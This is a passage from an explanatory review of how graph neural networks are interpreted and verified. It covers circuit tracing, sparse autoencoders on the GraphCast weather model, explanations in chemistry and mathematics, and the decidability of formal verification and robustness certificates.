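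*GraphUniverse* (2025) trained networks on graphs of 50 to 200 nodes and tested them on graphs of up to 700. Accuracy at assigning nodes to communities fell by only about 2%. But GIN, which adds up neighbours' states, learned to count triangles in the small graphs and failed on the larger ones. Message passing alone can't distinguish a six-node ring from two triangles, so GIN probably estimated the count from a correlated feature such as the number of neighbours.

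Variation in neighbour counts also affects how well learned rules generalize to larger graphs. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) trained neural networks on 64-node graphs to predict how quantities such as infection levels change over time, and tested them on graphs of up to 8,192 nodes. For several kinds of dynamics, errors grew with graph size when some nodes had far more neighbours than others, and grew less when neighbour counts were similar.

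Shortest paths avoid this problem because the minimum of a hundred distances is no larger than the minimum of three, whereas a sum can grow far beyond anything in the training data. Wittig and colleagues show that their guarantee fails for a network that only counts neighbours if a node can have any number of them, because no finite set of training graphs can then be close to every possible graph.

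### Tracing a circuit

Nerem and colleagues predicted which parameters a sparse shortest-path network should need. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding such parameters in a trained network. They looked for a circuit, a small part of the network's internal computation that reproduces a particular behaviour. The circuit consists of connections between individual neurons, not edges of the input graph.

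They used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of removing each connection without having to remove them one by one. It uses the same approximation as the edge gradients discussed earlier. The researchers run the network on a normal input and on a corrupted one, for example with every edge length set to zero. For each connection, they then multiply the change in the sending neuron's value by how sensitive the output is to the receiving neuron. Estimating the effects for all the connections takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

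GNNs add a complication, because every node uses the same neurons. Each connection therefore has a separate score at every node, and MINAR averages them:

$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big(z_i'^{\,v}-z_i^{\,v}\big)\frac{\partial \mathcal L_v}{\partial \psi_j}$$

where $V$ is the set of nodes, and $z_i^{\,v}$ and $z_i'^{\,v}$ are the values of neuron $i$ at node $v$ on the normal and corrupted inputs. $\mathcal L_v$ measures the difference between the two outputs at $v$, and $\psi_j$ is the receiving neuron. MINAR then averages over graphs and takes the absolute value. Because the absolute value comes last, a connection with a score of 1 at half the nodes and −1 at the other half would get an overall score of zero.

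MINAR builds the circuit by taking the highest-scoring connection, adding the highest-scoring path from input to output that contains it, and repeating. The result is a small network that can run by itself.

He, Jenne and colleagues trained a two-layer network on two steps of Bellman-Ford, using the same sparsity penalty as Nerem and colleagues. MINAR selected 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, exactly those the theory predicted. The full network had a test error of 0.0578. The 10 connections alone had an error of 0.0545, and removing them from the network raised its error to 21,870.7. (The measure divides by the network's output, so it becomes very large when outputs are close to zero.) The 10 connections were therefore both sufficient and necessary on the test graphs, which had up to 200 nodes.

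The sparsity penalty was largely responsible for this result, because choosing the connections with the largest weights found the same circuit. The penalty took time to work. The full network performed well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but at that point the circuit had 73 connections. It had 31 after 2,000 rounds and 10 by 3,000. An investigator who examined the network as soon as it became accurate would have found a much more complicated mechanism.

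In another version, the aggregation left out the node's own distance, so the update function had to compare it with the best distance from a neighbour. By reading the weights of a 17-connection circuit, the researchers found that the network had learned to take a minimum by subtraction:

$$\min(a,b)=a-\max(0,\,a-b)$$

### A shortcut that testing missed

The researchers then trained a network to also output whether the source could reach each node within two steps. Breadth-first search, the usual algorithm for this, spreads a mark outwards from the source and ignores edge lengths. The network had a separate input for the mark, and it predicted reachability with 100% accuracy on the test graphs.

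MINAR found an 11-connection circuit that was almost identical to the one for shortest paths. The reachability output was

$$-0.2927\times(\text{internal distance})+2.6463$$

and a positive result meant "reachable". The network had skipped breadth-first search and was checking whether the distance it had already calculated was small. This worked because unreachable nodes kept their very large starting distance. But according to the formula, any node with an internal distance above about 9 counts as unreachable, so long enough edges should make the network wrong about nodes that the source can reach.

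An auditor would want interpretability to reveal problems like this shortcut. Testing on hundreds of graphs, many of them far larger than the training graphs, gave no sign of it, but the equation shows both the shortcut and how to construct a graph that exposes it. The researchers still had to inspect the weights themselves, which was possible because there were so few.

### From small sparse networks to ordinary ones

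He, Jenne and colleagues also tried a harder case, training a single network on seven graph algorithms. The part they analysed had 99,712 connections. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes, and the table shows the network's accuracy on new graphs of 16 and 80 nodes.

| Task | 16 nodes | 80 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Depth-first search | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| Shortest paths (Dijkstra) | 93.4% | 81.5% |
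| Shortest paths (Bellman-Ford) | 93.8% | 82.6% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Prim) | 81.2% | 48.2% |
| Nodes whose removal splits the graph | 94.6% | 97.4% |
| Edges whose removal splits the graph | 78.7% | 88.2% |

MINAR found circuits for each task that used less than 1% of the connections. The circuits for the two shortest-path algorithms and for spanning trees overlapped substantially, as did those for depth-first search and the two splitting tasks. These overlaps are plausible because the first three tasks all use edge lengths, and the standard methods for the splitting tasks use depth-first search. But the researchers only located the circuits and did not work out what any of them computes, so they had no equations for the calculations. Several of these networks had clearly not learned the textbook algorithms, because they stopped working on larger graphs.

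A simpler score, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, often matched or beat attribution patching on these tasks. But on the sparse shortest-path network, it was the only method that failed to find the 10-connection circuit. The best method on a small network with a known answer may therefore not be the best on a larger one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also warns that most circuit-finding methods offer no guarantees, and that small changes to the input can stop a circuit from matching the full network.

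In all the clearest successes, the underlying law or algorithm was simple and training favoured small messages or few parameters. Such restrictions don't have to reduce accuracy. With the L1 penalty, Cranmer and colleagues got their most accurate predictions in most of their simulations, and Nerem and colleagues got better results on unfamiliar graphs. Designers of scientific models therefore have good reason to try these restrictions.

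An auditor usually has to examine a network that somebody else trained for accuracy alone. Chemprop's states contain 300 numbers by default, and chemists don't know of a short formula for toxicity that its message function might encode. The closest comparison is the standard network of Cranmer and colleagues, which has 100-number messages. Symbolic regression recovered none of the eight force laws from it. For dense networks like these, some researchers first use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each state as a longer list of features that are mostly zero.

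## Case studies: what inspection found in weather, chemistry and mathematics

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is a graph neural network trained only to forecast accurately. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. For a ten-day forecast, it runs 40 times, with each prediction fed back in as input. Its designers fitted its 36.7 million weights to about 40 years of reconstructed global weather.

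GraphCast first transfers weather data from a grid of latitudes and longitudes to a mesh of 40,962 nodes covering the globe. It then runs 16 layers of message passing on the mesh and converts the result back to the grid. Each node's state is a vector of 512 numbers.

The designers built the mesh from an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split every face into four smaller triangles, did this six times, and kept the edges from every stage. Because the edges from the early stages are long, every node is at most six hops from one of the original corners, and those corners are at most three hops apart, so no two nodes are more than 15 hops apart. With 16 layers, a node's final state can depend on the weather anywhere on Earth. The locality proof therefore excludes nothing, and a list of important mesh edges would mean little to a meteorologist. *Towards mechanistic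 understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) looks for meaningful patterns inside the node states instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

Because a single neuron (one of the numbers in a state) often responds to several unrelated things, MacMillan and Ouellette used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each state $v$ as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary:

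$$v\approx b+\sum_{j}\alpha_j w_j,\qquad\text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \alpha_j \text{ nonzero}$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Each feature $w_j$ is a direction in the space of states, and $\alpha_j$ is its activation. Suppose a state has two numbers, one per neuron, and the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The state $(3,4)$ is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, but also 5 times the third. Training a sparse autoencoder favors the second description because it uses only one feature, even though that feature involves both neurons.

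A small network computes the activations and sets all but the $k$ largest to zero. Training adjusts this network and the dictionary so that the combinations reproduce the states as closely as possible. Nobody specifies which concepts to look for, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

MacMillan and Ouellette concentrated on layer 8, halfway through the mesh computation. They ran GraphCast on four decades of weather at six-hour intervals and collected 2.39 billion node states. Because the nodes share one rule, their states are all of the same kind, and each snapshot of the weather supplies 40,962 training examples, one per node. The autoencoder behind their main results has 4,096 features, of which at most 32 are active at any node.

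### A feature that follows cyclones

To test whether any feature represented tropical cyclones, the researchers used crowdsourced maps of the storms' outlines. For each feature, they fitted a simple classifier that predicts from the feature's activation whether a node lies inside a cyclone. They scored the predictions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that are flagged).

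The best feature, number 3243, had an F1 of 0.48 for 2019 to 2021, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The feature was active in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.01 exaggerates how uninformative the neurons are. Only about one node in 10,000 is in a cyclone, so a neuron that flagged 99% of the cyclone nodes and 1% of the others would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one, and its F1 would be 0.02. The researchers also trained the classifiers to give cyclone and non-cyclone nodes equal total weight, which encourages false alarms. A feature that is exactly zero at most nodes avoids these more easily than a neuron does. A classifier that combined all 512 neurons might have done much better than any single one.

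The method worked less well for other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, a single neuron had an F1 of 0.30, better than the best feature from one of the autoencoders. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest this is because atmospheric rivers correlate strongly with the amount of water vapour in the air. No feature corresponded well to atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled pressure system holds up the normal movement of weather, and the best F1 was 0.1.

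### Strengthening and weakening a hurricane

A feature can correlate with cyclones without affecting the forecast. To test for an effect, MacMillan and Ouellette changed the activation of feature 3243 while GraphCast was running. Their procedure amounts to replacing each node's state at layer 8 with

$$v+\gamma\,\alpha_f w_f$$

where $f$ is the cyclone feature and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. A $\gamma$ of 0.1 increases the activation by 10%, and a $\gamma$ of −0.1 reduces it by 10%. The rest of the state stays as it was, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Where the feature is inactive, nothing changes, so the procedure can strengthen a storm that GraphCast already represents but cannot directly create one elsewhere.

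They applied this at every step of a ten-day forecast for Hurricane Ida, starting as the storm began to intensify rapidly. Larger values of $\gamma$ gave stronger winds and lower central pressure, and smaller values gave the opposite. The storm kept roughly the same path and still weakened over land, except that the largest increase, 50%, produced a runaway storm that could not exist. The other cyclones they tried responded similarly.

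The researchers then checked the altered forecasts against physical laws. In a real hurricane, the inward pull of the low pressure roughly balances two outward forces on the circulating air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{v_\theta^2}{r}+f_c\,v_\theta$$

The left side is the force from the pressure difference, where $g$ is gravity, $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure and $r$ is the distance from the eye. The terms on the right are the centrifugal and Coriolis forces, where $v_\theta$ is the wind speed around the eye and $f_c$, which depends on latitude, sets the strength of the Coriolis force. The two sides would no longer match if the feature had changed only the wind, but they still matched closely for moderate values of $\gamma$. The forecasts also largely conserved mass and kept the usual vertical balance between pressure and gravity.

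This is good evidence that the feature affects the predicted strength of storms. It is weaker evidence that the feature contains a complete concept of a hurricane, because GraphCast's eight remaining layers could restore a realistic balance after the change, a possibility MacMillan and Ouellette raise. Pushing the same nodes equally far in random directions would help separate the two explanations.

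### Sea ice, seasons and the mesh

Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, although sea ice is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette think the model infers it from the weather. However, they tested only correlation, and sea ice has such a strong yearly cycle that a feature responding to polar temperatures could follow it too. A stricter test would check whether the features also pick out years with unusually little ice.

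The researchers also trained an autoencoder on a copy of GraphCast with random weights. The autoencoder's features still had daily and yearly cycles because the weather data passing through the network has them, so a regular cycle is no evidence that GraphCast learned anything in training. When the researchers compared the 20 most active features from each network by eye, those from the trained network looked much more like weather patterns, while those from the untrained one mostly marked particular regions. This makes it less likely that the autoencoder found its weather patterns in the data alone, but the researchers reported no cyclone score for the untrained network.

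Some features of the trained network followed the mesh instead of the weather, which is unsurprising given how the mesh was built. Each of the 12 original corners has edges from all seven levels of the mesh, so it has 35 neighbours. The nodes added in the last round of splitting make up three quarters of the total and have only 6 neighbours each. GraphCast adds up the messages that arrive at a node, so a corner receives nearly six times as many as most nodes do. Even if the weather were identical everywhere, colour refinement would distinguish the corners from these nodes.

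MacMillan and Ouellette don't know whether these features harm the forecasts. The weather does not depend on where the designers put the corners of an icosahedron, so the features may reveal a bias that a different mesh could remove. A sparse autoencoder treats all nodes alike, so it has to use part of its dictionary to describe the differences the mesh creates between them.

### The same cyclones in 80 autoencoders

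A sparse autoencoder retrained from a different random start may find different features. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters for cyclones. They trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers and compared the autoencoders' features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019.

For each feature, they measured how well its active area overlapped the storm, how closely its peak activation matched the storm's intensity, and how well its spatial pattern matched the pattern of low pressure. To estimate how many features share each property, they calculated an effective number

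$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total score. If one feature has the whole score, $N$ is 1, and if four features have equal shares, $N$ is 4.

In the main autoencoder at layer 8, $N$ was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703.1 for intensity. The number for intensity is hard to interpret, because a feature that stayed near the level of a typical storm would score well without following changes in intensity. One feature matched position best, with a median F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.203 for the next best. The same feature also matched the pressure pattern best.

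The leading feature was less distinct in some of the other autoencoders. Across the five at layer 8, its F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.512, and its lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one of them, a different feature matched the pressure pattern best. A claim such as "GraphCast has a cyclone feature" therefore depends partly on which autoencoder the researcher trained. In all five, however, several features shared information about a cyclone, and a few of them covered both position and pressure.

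The leading feature also responded weakly to young storms. In the early days of Hurricane Dorian in 2019, its activation was faint and covered only part of the storm, but its F1 score reached 0.846 at the hurricane's height. Anyone using the feature to monitor how GraphCast handles developing storms would get the least information when a warning is most useful.

Liu, Li and colleagues also compared each layer's leading feature with the storm's current position and its position six hours later. In the first seven layers, the features matched the current position at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards they matched the later position better, which makes sense for a network that predicts six hours ahead. The researchers note that these are correspondences, and that testing whether GraphCast relies on the features would require interventions like those on Hurricane Ida.

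### Do affinity predictors learn how molecules bind?

In chemistry, researchers have inspected networks they suspected of making correct predictions for the wrong reason. Drug designers want to predict how tightly a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. Many GNNs for this task take a graph of both molecules, with edges within the ligand, within the protein, and between the two, called interaction edges. If a network's predictions reflected how binding works, we would expect them to depend on the interaction edges.

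In 2022, Volkov and colleagues had already found that their networks predicted affinity about as well from the ligand or the protein alone as from a description that included the interactions. Copying the affinity of the most similar ligand or protein in the training data also worked well.

Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023), in *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, used explanations to look for the same problem. They trained six kinds of GNN on a standard dataset and estimated a Shapley value for every edge. They then counted how many of the most important edges belonged to the ligand, to the protein and to the interactions between them. Ligand edges strongly influenced the predictions. In some networks, interaction edges were more important when the predicted affinity was high. They concluded that the networks largely memorised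 ligands, but that some also learned interaction patterns.

A network can rely on the ligand without memorising particular molecules. Larger molecules tend to bind more tightly because they can touch the protein in more places, so the network could be using the ligand's size as a general rule. The Shapley values show where the network got its information but can't distinguish this from memorisation. Volkov and colleagues' comparison with the most similar ligands makes memorisation a more likely explanation.

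In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber and colleagues (2025) later found that a widely used training set contained many complexes very similar to those in the standard test. When they removed the overlaps and retrained leading models, test scores fell substantially. A new GNN from the same team kept its accuracy on the cleaned data, and its predictions became poor when the researchers removed the protein from the graph, as expected of a network that uses both molecules. The 2023 result therefore applies to particular networks and a flawed dataset, and does not show a limit on what GNNs can learn about binding.

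### Explanations in the search for antibiotics

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong and colleagues (2024) used explanations to choose what to test in the laboratory. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and human cells. They then used Chemprop to train groups of GNNs on the results, and predicted the activity and toxicity of about 12 million other compounds.

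The researchers next looked for the part of each molecule that mattered in the compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity. They used a tree search to trim each molecule down to a small substructure, which they called a rationale, that the network still predicted to be active. Several compounds with the same rationale formed a candidate class of antibiotics.

The researchers bought and tested 283 compounds. Those in the candidate classes were more likely to be active. One class worked against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus*, and reduced infections in mice.

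Few explanations of GNNs have led to a result of such practical value. However, the experiments tested the chemistry, not whether the explanations were faithful to the network. The network may also respond to features of the full molecule outside the rationale. A chemist might have found some of the same classes by grouping the promising compounds by shared substructures, without looking inside the network. The search only required the rationales to point to useful compounds more often than chance.

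### Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials

In mathematics, a GNN helped researchers find a pattern that they could then study without it. The pattern concerns permutations, which are ways to order a list. Permutations can be drawn as the nodes of a graph, where an edge joins any two that differ by one swap and points to the one further from sorted order. The nodes and edges on all the directed paths from one permutation to another form a Bruhat interval. For example, the interval from 123 to 321 contains all six orderings of three items and has nine edges.

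Each interval has a Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial, which is important in the study of symmetry. For three items the polynomial is always 1. With four items other cases appear, such as $1+q$ for the interval from 1324 to 3412. Mathematicians define the polynomials by a complicated recurrence that uses the permutations themselves. In the 1980s George Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured that the permutations are unnecessary, and that two intervals with the same shape always have the same polynomial. This is the combinatorial invariance conjecture. (The full version covers a wider family of groups, in which reflections take the place of swaps.)

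Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a four-step message-passing network to predict the polynomial's coefficients from the unlabelled interval. The network was reasonably accurate.

This accuracy was informative because the network was permutation invariant. If two intervals with the same shape had different polynomials, an invariant network would get at least one of them wrong. Good accuracy therefore supported the conjecture, at least for intervals like those in the data. A network that received the permutations as input could have been just as accurate even if the conjecture were false.

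To find out what the network used, the researchers calculated how sensitive its error $L$ was to each node's features $x_v$ and kept the nodes above a threshold $C_k$:

$$S_G=\left\{v\in G:\ \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|>C_k\right\}$$

They then grouped the edges between these nodes by which items each edge swaps, and compared the counts with those for the whole dataset. Swaps involving the first or last item, called extremal reflections, were unusually common for predictions of the coefficients of $q^3$ and $q^4$, which mathematicians understand less well than the lower ones.

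The mathematicians on the team had to work out for themselves why these swaps mattered. They found that the extremal reflections divide an interval into two parts. One is a smaller interval, on permutations of one fewer item. The other has the structure of a hypercube, a graph whose nodes are the subsets of a set and whose edges each add one element. They proved a formula for calculating the polynomial from this division. When Davies and colleagues trained a network on a representation based on the new idea, it was significantly more accurate.

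The formula didn't settle the conjecture, because identifying the extremal reflections requires the labels. An unlabelled interval can have several hypercube decompositions, and its shape doesn't show which of them came from the first or last item. The team therefore conjectured that the formula gives the right answer for every hypercube decomposition, which would imply combinatorial invariance for permutations.

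### Where the conjecture stands

For the next few years mathematicians proved special cases. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (Zannoni, 2026) lists the progress up to May 2026. One group had used hypercube decompositions to prove the conjecture for a class of intervals called elementary. A different approach, dividing the paths through an interval into groups called flipclasses, had led to a proof for permutations whenever the top of the interval is at most ten steps above the bottom. Also in 2026, Grant Barkley, Christian Gaetz and Thomas Lam proved that the coefficient of $q$ depends only on simple combinatorial data, as Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz* describes.

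In October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model proved the whole conjecture. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company asked the model to try about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and released 722 manuscripts together, including this proof.

The proof establishes that the shape of an interval determines the polynomial, but not that the formula works for every hypercube decomposition. *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (Libedinsky, 2026) describes the problem of defining the polynomials directly from the shape as still wide open. *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group* (Caselli and Marietti, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this for some intervals, including all those that start at the sorted order or one step above it. A stronger conjecture about flipclasses also remains open, and *Flip Combinatorial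 Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (Esposito, Marietti and Paolini, 2026) proves a first substantial case of an even stronger version.

### Automating the search for patterns

*PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates the way Davies and colleagues worked. A large language model chooses a prediction task, generates examples, trains a small model and interprets it. The language model then proposes a conjecture, searches for counterexamples, and tries to prove the conjecture if it finds none. The small models include decision trees and transformers, so the method does not depend on graphs.

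The researchers applied the system to five well-known problems, and it proved new theorems related to four of them. One theorem restricted what a counterexample to combinatorial invariance could look like, but OpenAI's proof of the conjecture soon made it unnecessary. At one point, the system kept finding larger and larger examples of the same phenomenon until the researchers told it to look for a general construction.

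Two of the reported failures are relevant to the other cases. In one experiment, features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.9854 on a prediction task, where 1 is perfect, while random combinations of the same neurons scored 0.9855. The autoencoder therefore added nothing, but a researcher without the random comparison could easily have mistaken 0.9854 for a success. In another experiment, a classifier's output depended on the order of two permutations, although the quantity it was predicting does not. An architecture that ignores input order would have ruled this out before training.

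Interpretation did help in a controlled comparison by Zeng and colleagues, where evidence from intervening on a model's internal parts led the system to choose better parts to study and to find rules that held more generally.

### What the graph contributed, and who checked

| Case | Contribution of the graph structure | Method of inspection | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | One rule for all nodes gives many examples per snapshot, but the mesh adds features of its own | Sparse autoencoder (suits any network) | Storm records, interventions and physical laws |
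| Binding affinity | Edges sort into ligand, protein and interaction | Shapley values for edges | Withheld inputs and cleaned data |
| Antibiotics | Parts of the graph are chemical substructures | Tree search over substructures | Tests on bacteria and mice |
| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Invariance makes accuracy evidence for the conjecture | Gradients (suit any network) | Mathematical proof |

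The graph helped most where its parts already meant something to specialists. Chemists could test a substructure and mathematicians could name a type of swap, but nobody studies the edges of GraphCast's mesh for their own sake. The formal properties helped less often, since only the work on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials depended on permutation invariance and none of the four cases used locality to rule out an explanation.

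The laboratory results and the proofs confirmed claims about bacteria and permutations that would be true even if the networks had based their predictions on something else. The interventions on GraphCast and the removal of the protein from the binding graph instead tested the networks themselves.

Explanations that are often wrong can still be useful to scientists, because experiments or proofs will weed out the bad suggestions. An auditor deciding whether to trust a network needs the explanation itself to be correct, which the antibiotic and mathematical work did not have to establish.

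## Verification and certificates: proving how a network will behave

An auditor can try formal verification instead of relying on an explanation. This means proving that a network has a precisely stated property on every allowed input. *Degree-Bounded Satisfiability of Local MPNNs with Sum Aggregation Is NEXPTIME-Hard* (Sälzer, 2026) gives the example "a red node is never accepted if it has more than three blue neighbours", where accepting a node means answering yes for it. Testing can disprove this property by finding one counterexample, such as an accepted red node with four blue neighbours, but it can't prove the property because there are infinitely many graphs.

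A robustness certificate proves something narrower. Suppose a network rejects a particular red node in a particular graph. A certificate might prove that the network would still reject this node if anyone deleted up to two edges. These deletions can produce only finitely many graphs, so a computer could in principle check them all.

### Turning a property into a search

Researchers usually study properties of all graphs through the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a given network accepts at least one node in at least one graph. To check the red-node property, we can enlarge the network so that it accepts a node if and only if the original network accepts it and the node is red with at least four blue neighbours. We build the extra entries using the recipe for turning graded modal logic into layers. The enlarged network is satisfiable exactly when the property is false.

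Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable*, give three examples of questions that reduce to satisfiability in this way:

- Does the network classify every power plant with over a thousand users as essential?
- Does every plant that it classifies as essential have at least three substations?
- Can it classify a plant as essential if the plant is a wind farm with a capacity below 12 megawatts?

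For the last question, the auditor may hope to find such a graph, because it would show that the network has not ruled out small wind farms altogether.

### A problem no algorithm can solve

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, proved that some of these questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly for every network. Their proof concerns networks that classify whole graphs, and it uses a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. The puzzle supplies a set of tiles, each with a word on the top and another on the bottom:

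| Tile | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | aab | aa |
| 2 | b | abb |
| 3 | ba | bb |

The goal is to place tiles in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. The order 1, 3, 1, 2 works, because both rows read aabbaaabb. We can use each tile as often as we like, so a solution may be extremely long, and no algorithm can determine for every set of tiles whether a solution exists.

Sälzer and Lange represent a solution as a graph with a chain of nodes for the letters on top, another chain for the letters on the bottom, and extra edges that mark where each tile begins. A message-passing layer can check whether each node and its neighbours fit together correctly, and give the node an error of 0 if they do and a positive error if they don't. The readout adds up the errors, so the network can output 0 on some graph exactly when the puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can decide for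 every network whether it can output 0, because that algorithm would also solve every such puzzle.

We may still be able to verify a particular network. The theorem only means that every verification program will give a wrong answer or no answer for some networks.

Sälzer and Lange also proved that verification is possible for networks that classify nodes if the number of neighbours per node is limited. The locality proof shows that a two-layer network's output at a node depends only on what lies within two hops. If each node has at most three neighbours, we can unroll this region into a tree with at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 nodes. There are finitely many such trees. For each one, the algorithm writes out the computation as an ordinary neural network and uses a known method to check whether any choice of features gives the unwanted output.

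### How the answer depends on the network

Sälzer surveys the results for other kinds of network, and the table below combines them with the theorem about whole-graph classifiers. The table uses two measures of difficulty. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve using memory limited to a fixed power of the input's length. All known methods for them can take exponential time. NEXPTIME-complete problems are probably harder. A "yes" answer may need exponentially long evidence, so even checking it can take exponential time.

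ReLU is an activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0, and truncated ReLU also replaces numbers above 1 with 1.

| Aggregation | Activation | Numbers | Neighbours per node | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over neighbours | Truncated ReLU | Exact, features 0 or 1 | No limit | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Sum over neighbours | ReLU | Exact, features 0 or 1 | No limit | No |
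| Sum or maximum over neighbours, monotonic | ReLU | Exact, features 0 or 1 | No limit | Yes |
| Sums over neighbours and over all nodes, in separate layers | Truncated ReLU | Exact, features 0 or 1 | No limit | Yes, exact difficulty unknown |
| Sums over neighbours and over all nodes, in the same layer | Truncated ReLU | Exact, features 0 or 1 | No limit | No |
| Sum over neighbours, then a readout | ReLU | Exact, features any number | No limit | No |
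| Sum over neighbours | Many kinds | Limited precision | No limit | Yes, PSPACE-complete |
| Sums over neighbours and over all nodes | Many kinds | Limited precision | No limit | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |
| Sum over neighbours | Either ReLU | Exact, features any fraction | At most 3, or another given limit | Yes, NEXPTIME-complete |

(The two rows for limited precision are about directed graphs.)

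Benedikt, Lu and Tan (2024), in *Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations*, proved several of these results by translating networks into logics that compare counts. A simple case shows why this can work for local networks. Suppose all weights are multiples of 0.1 and all features are 0 or 1. After one layer with truncated ReLU, each entry of a node's state is one of the 11 numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, no matter how many neighbours the node has. After two layers, each entry has at most 101 possible values.

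There are therefore only finitely many kinds of neighbour, and the algorithm only has to find how many of each kind would produce the unwanted output. Locality also lets it give each neighbour its own branch of the graph, so a choice in one branch doesn't affect the others. This argument fails with ordinary ReLU, because a state can then record a count of any size.

A global sum makes verification harder because every node contributes to the same total, so changing one branch can affect nodes everywhere. Chernobrovkin and colleagues point out that a global sum doesn't make a network much harder to run. We could replace the sum with a second kind of edge between every pair of nodes, but a verifier would then have to consider only graphs in which those edges join every pair, and this condition is not local.

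Sälzer and Lange note that verification also becomes undecidable for networks without a readout if the property only concerns graphs in which one node is joined to all the others, because that node can collect the errors. The virtual nodes that designers add to help information travel are connected in this way.

*Deciding two-variable logic with global and local Presburger quantification* (Benedikt, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem becomes decidable with truncated ReLU when local and global sums are in separate layers. This is encouraging because designers generally use a global sum only at the end. The tile puzzle also needs only a readout at the end, but its proof relies on ordinary ReLU and on features that can be any number.

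### Three neighbours and unlimited precision

Sälzer proved that when features can be any fraction, verification remains NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, even if each node has at most three neighbours. The idea behind the proof came from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and Sälzer wrote the paper with further help from it.

The proof stores the history of a long computation in a tree. For an eight-step computation, the root holds the state of the computation at the start and after step 8. One of its children holds the states at the start and after step 4, and the other holds the states after steps 4 and 8. The halving continues until each leaf holds two consecutive states. Every node has at most one parent and two children, and it can check locally that its interval matches those of its children. The nodes then pass any errors up to the root.

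A tree with $h$ levels below the root covers $2^h$ steps, so a small network can check an exponentially long computation. Each situation includes the computer's entire memory, which can also be exponentially long. A few features can still hold the whole situation, because the digits of one fraction can encode any amount of text. If the features came from a fixed finite list, the problem would be in PSPACE.

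Real networks store rounded numbers, so the results for limited precision describe them better. Chernobrovkin and colleagues found that storing weights in 8 bits generally changed accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. But rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms, and their theorem assumes that the network always adds in a fixed order. A proof therefore might not apply exactly to the network as a computer runs it.

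They also considered looking only for counterexamples with at most a given number of nodes. This problem is NP-complete, which means that a counterexample is easy to check but may be very hard to find. They built a prototype that translates the network into code and passes it to an existing program checker. The prototype became dramatically slower when the graphs went from one node to two, and a counterexample to the red-node property needs at least five.

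### Certifying one prediction

Robustness questions about a single graph are always decidable, but the number of altered graphs to consider grows quickly. If 50 edges can affect a prediction and an attacker may delete up to 10 of them, there are about 13 billion possibilities. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) proves that the problem is coNP-complete. A successful attack can be checked quickly and proves that a prediction is not robust, but nobody knows a quick way to prove robustness in every case.

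Their program, Roblight, works with partial graphs, in which each edge is present, absent or unknown. It starts by marking every edge that the attacker may change as unknown, and then repeats these steps:

1. Set the unknown edges as they are in the original graph and run the network. If the prediction has changed, Roblight has found an attack.
2. Otherwise, calculate a lower and an upper bound for every node's state, layer by layer, that hold however the unknown edges turn out. If the bounds rule out a different prediction, this partial graph is safe.
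3. If neither step settles the matter, choose an unknown edge and examine two cases, one with the edge and one without it. The case that differs from the original graph uses up one of the attacker's changes.

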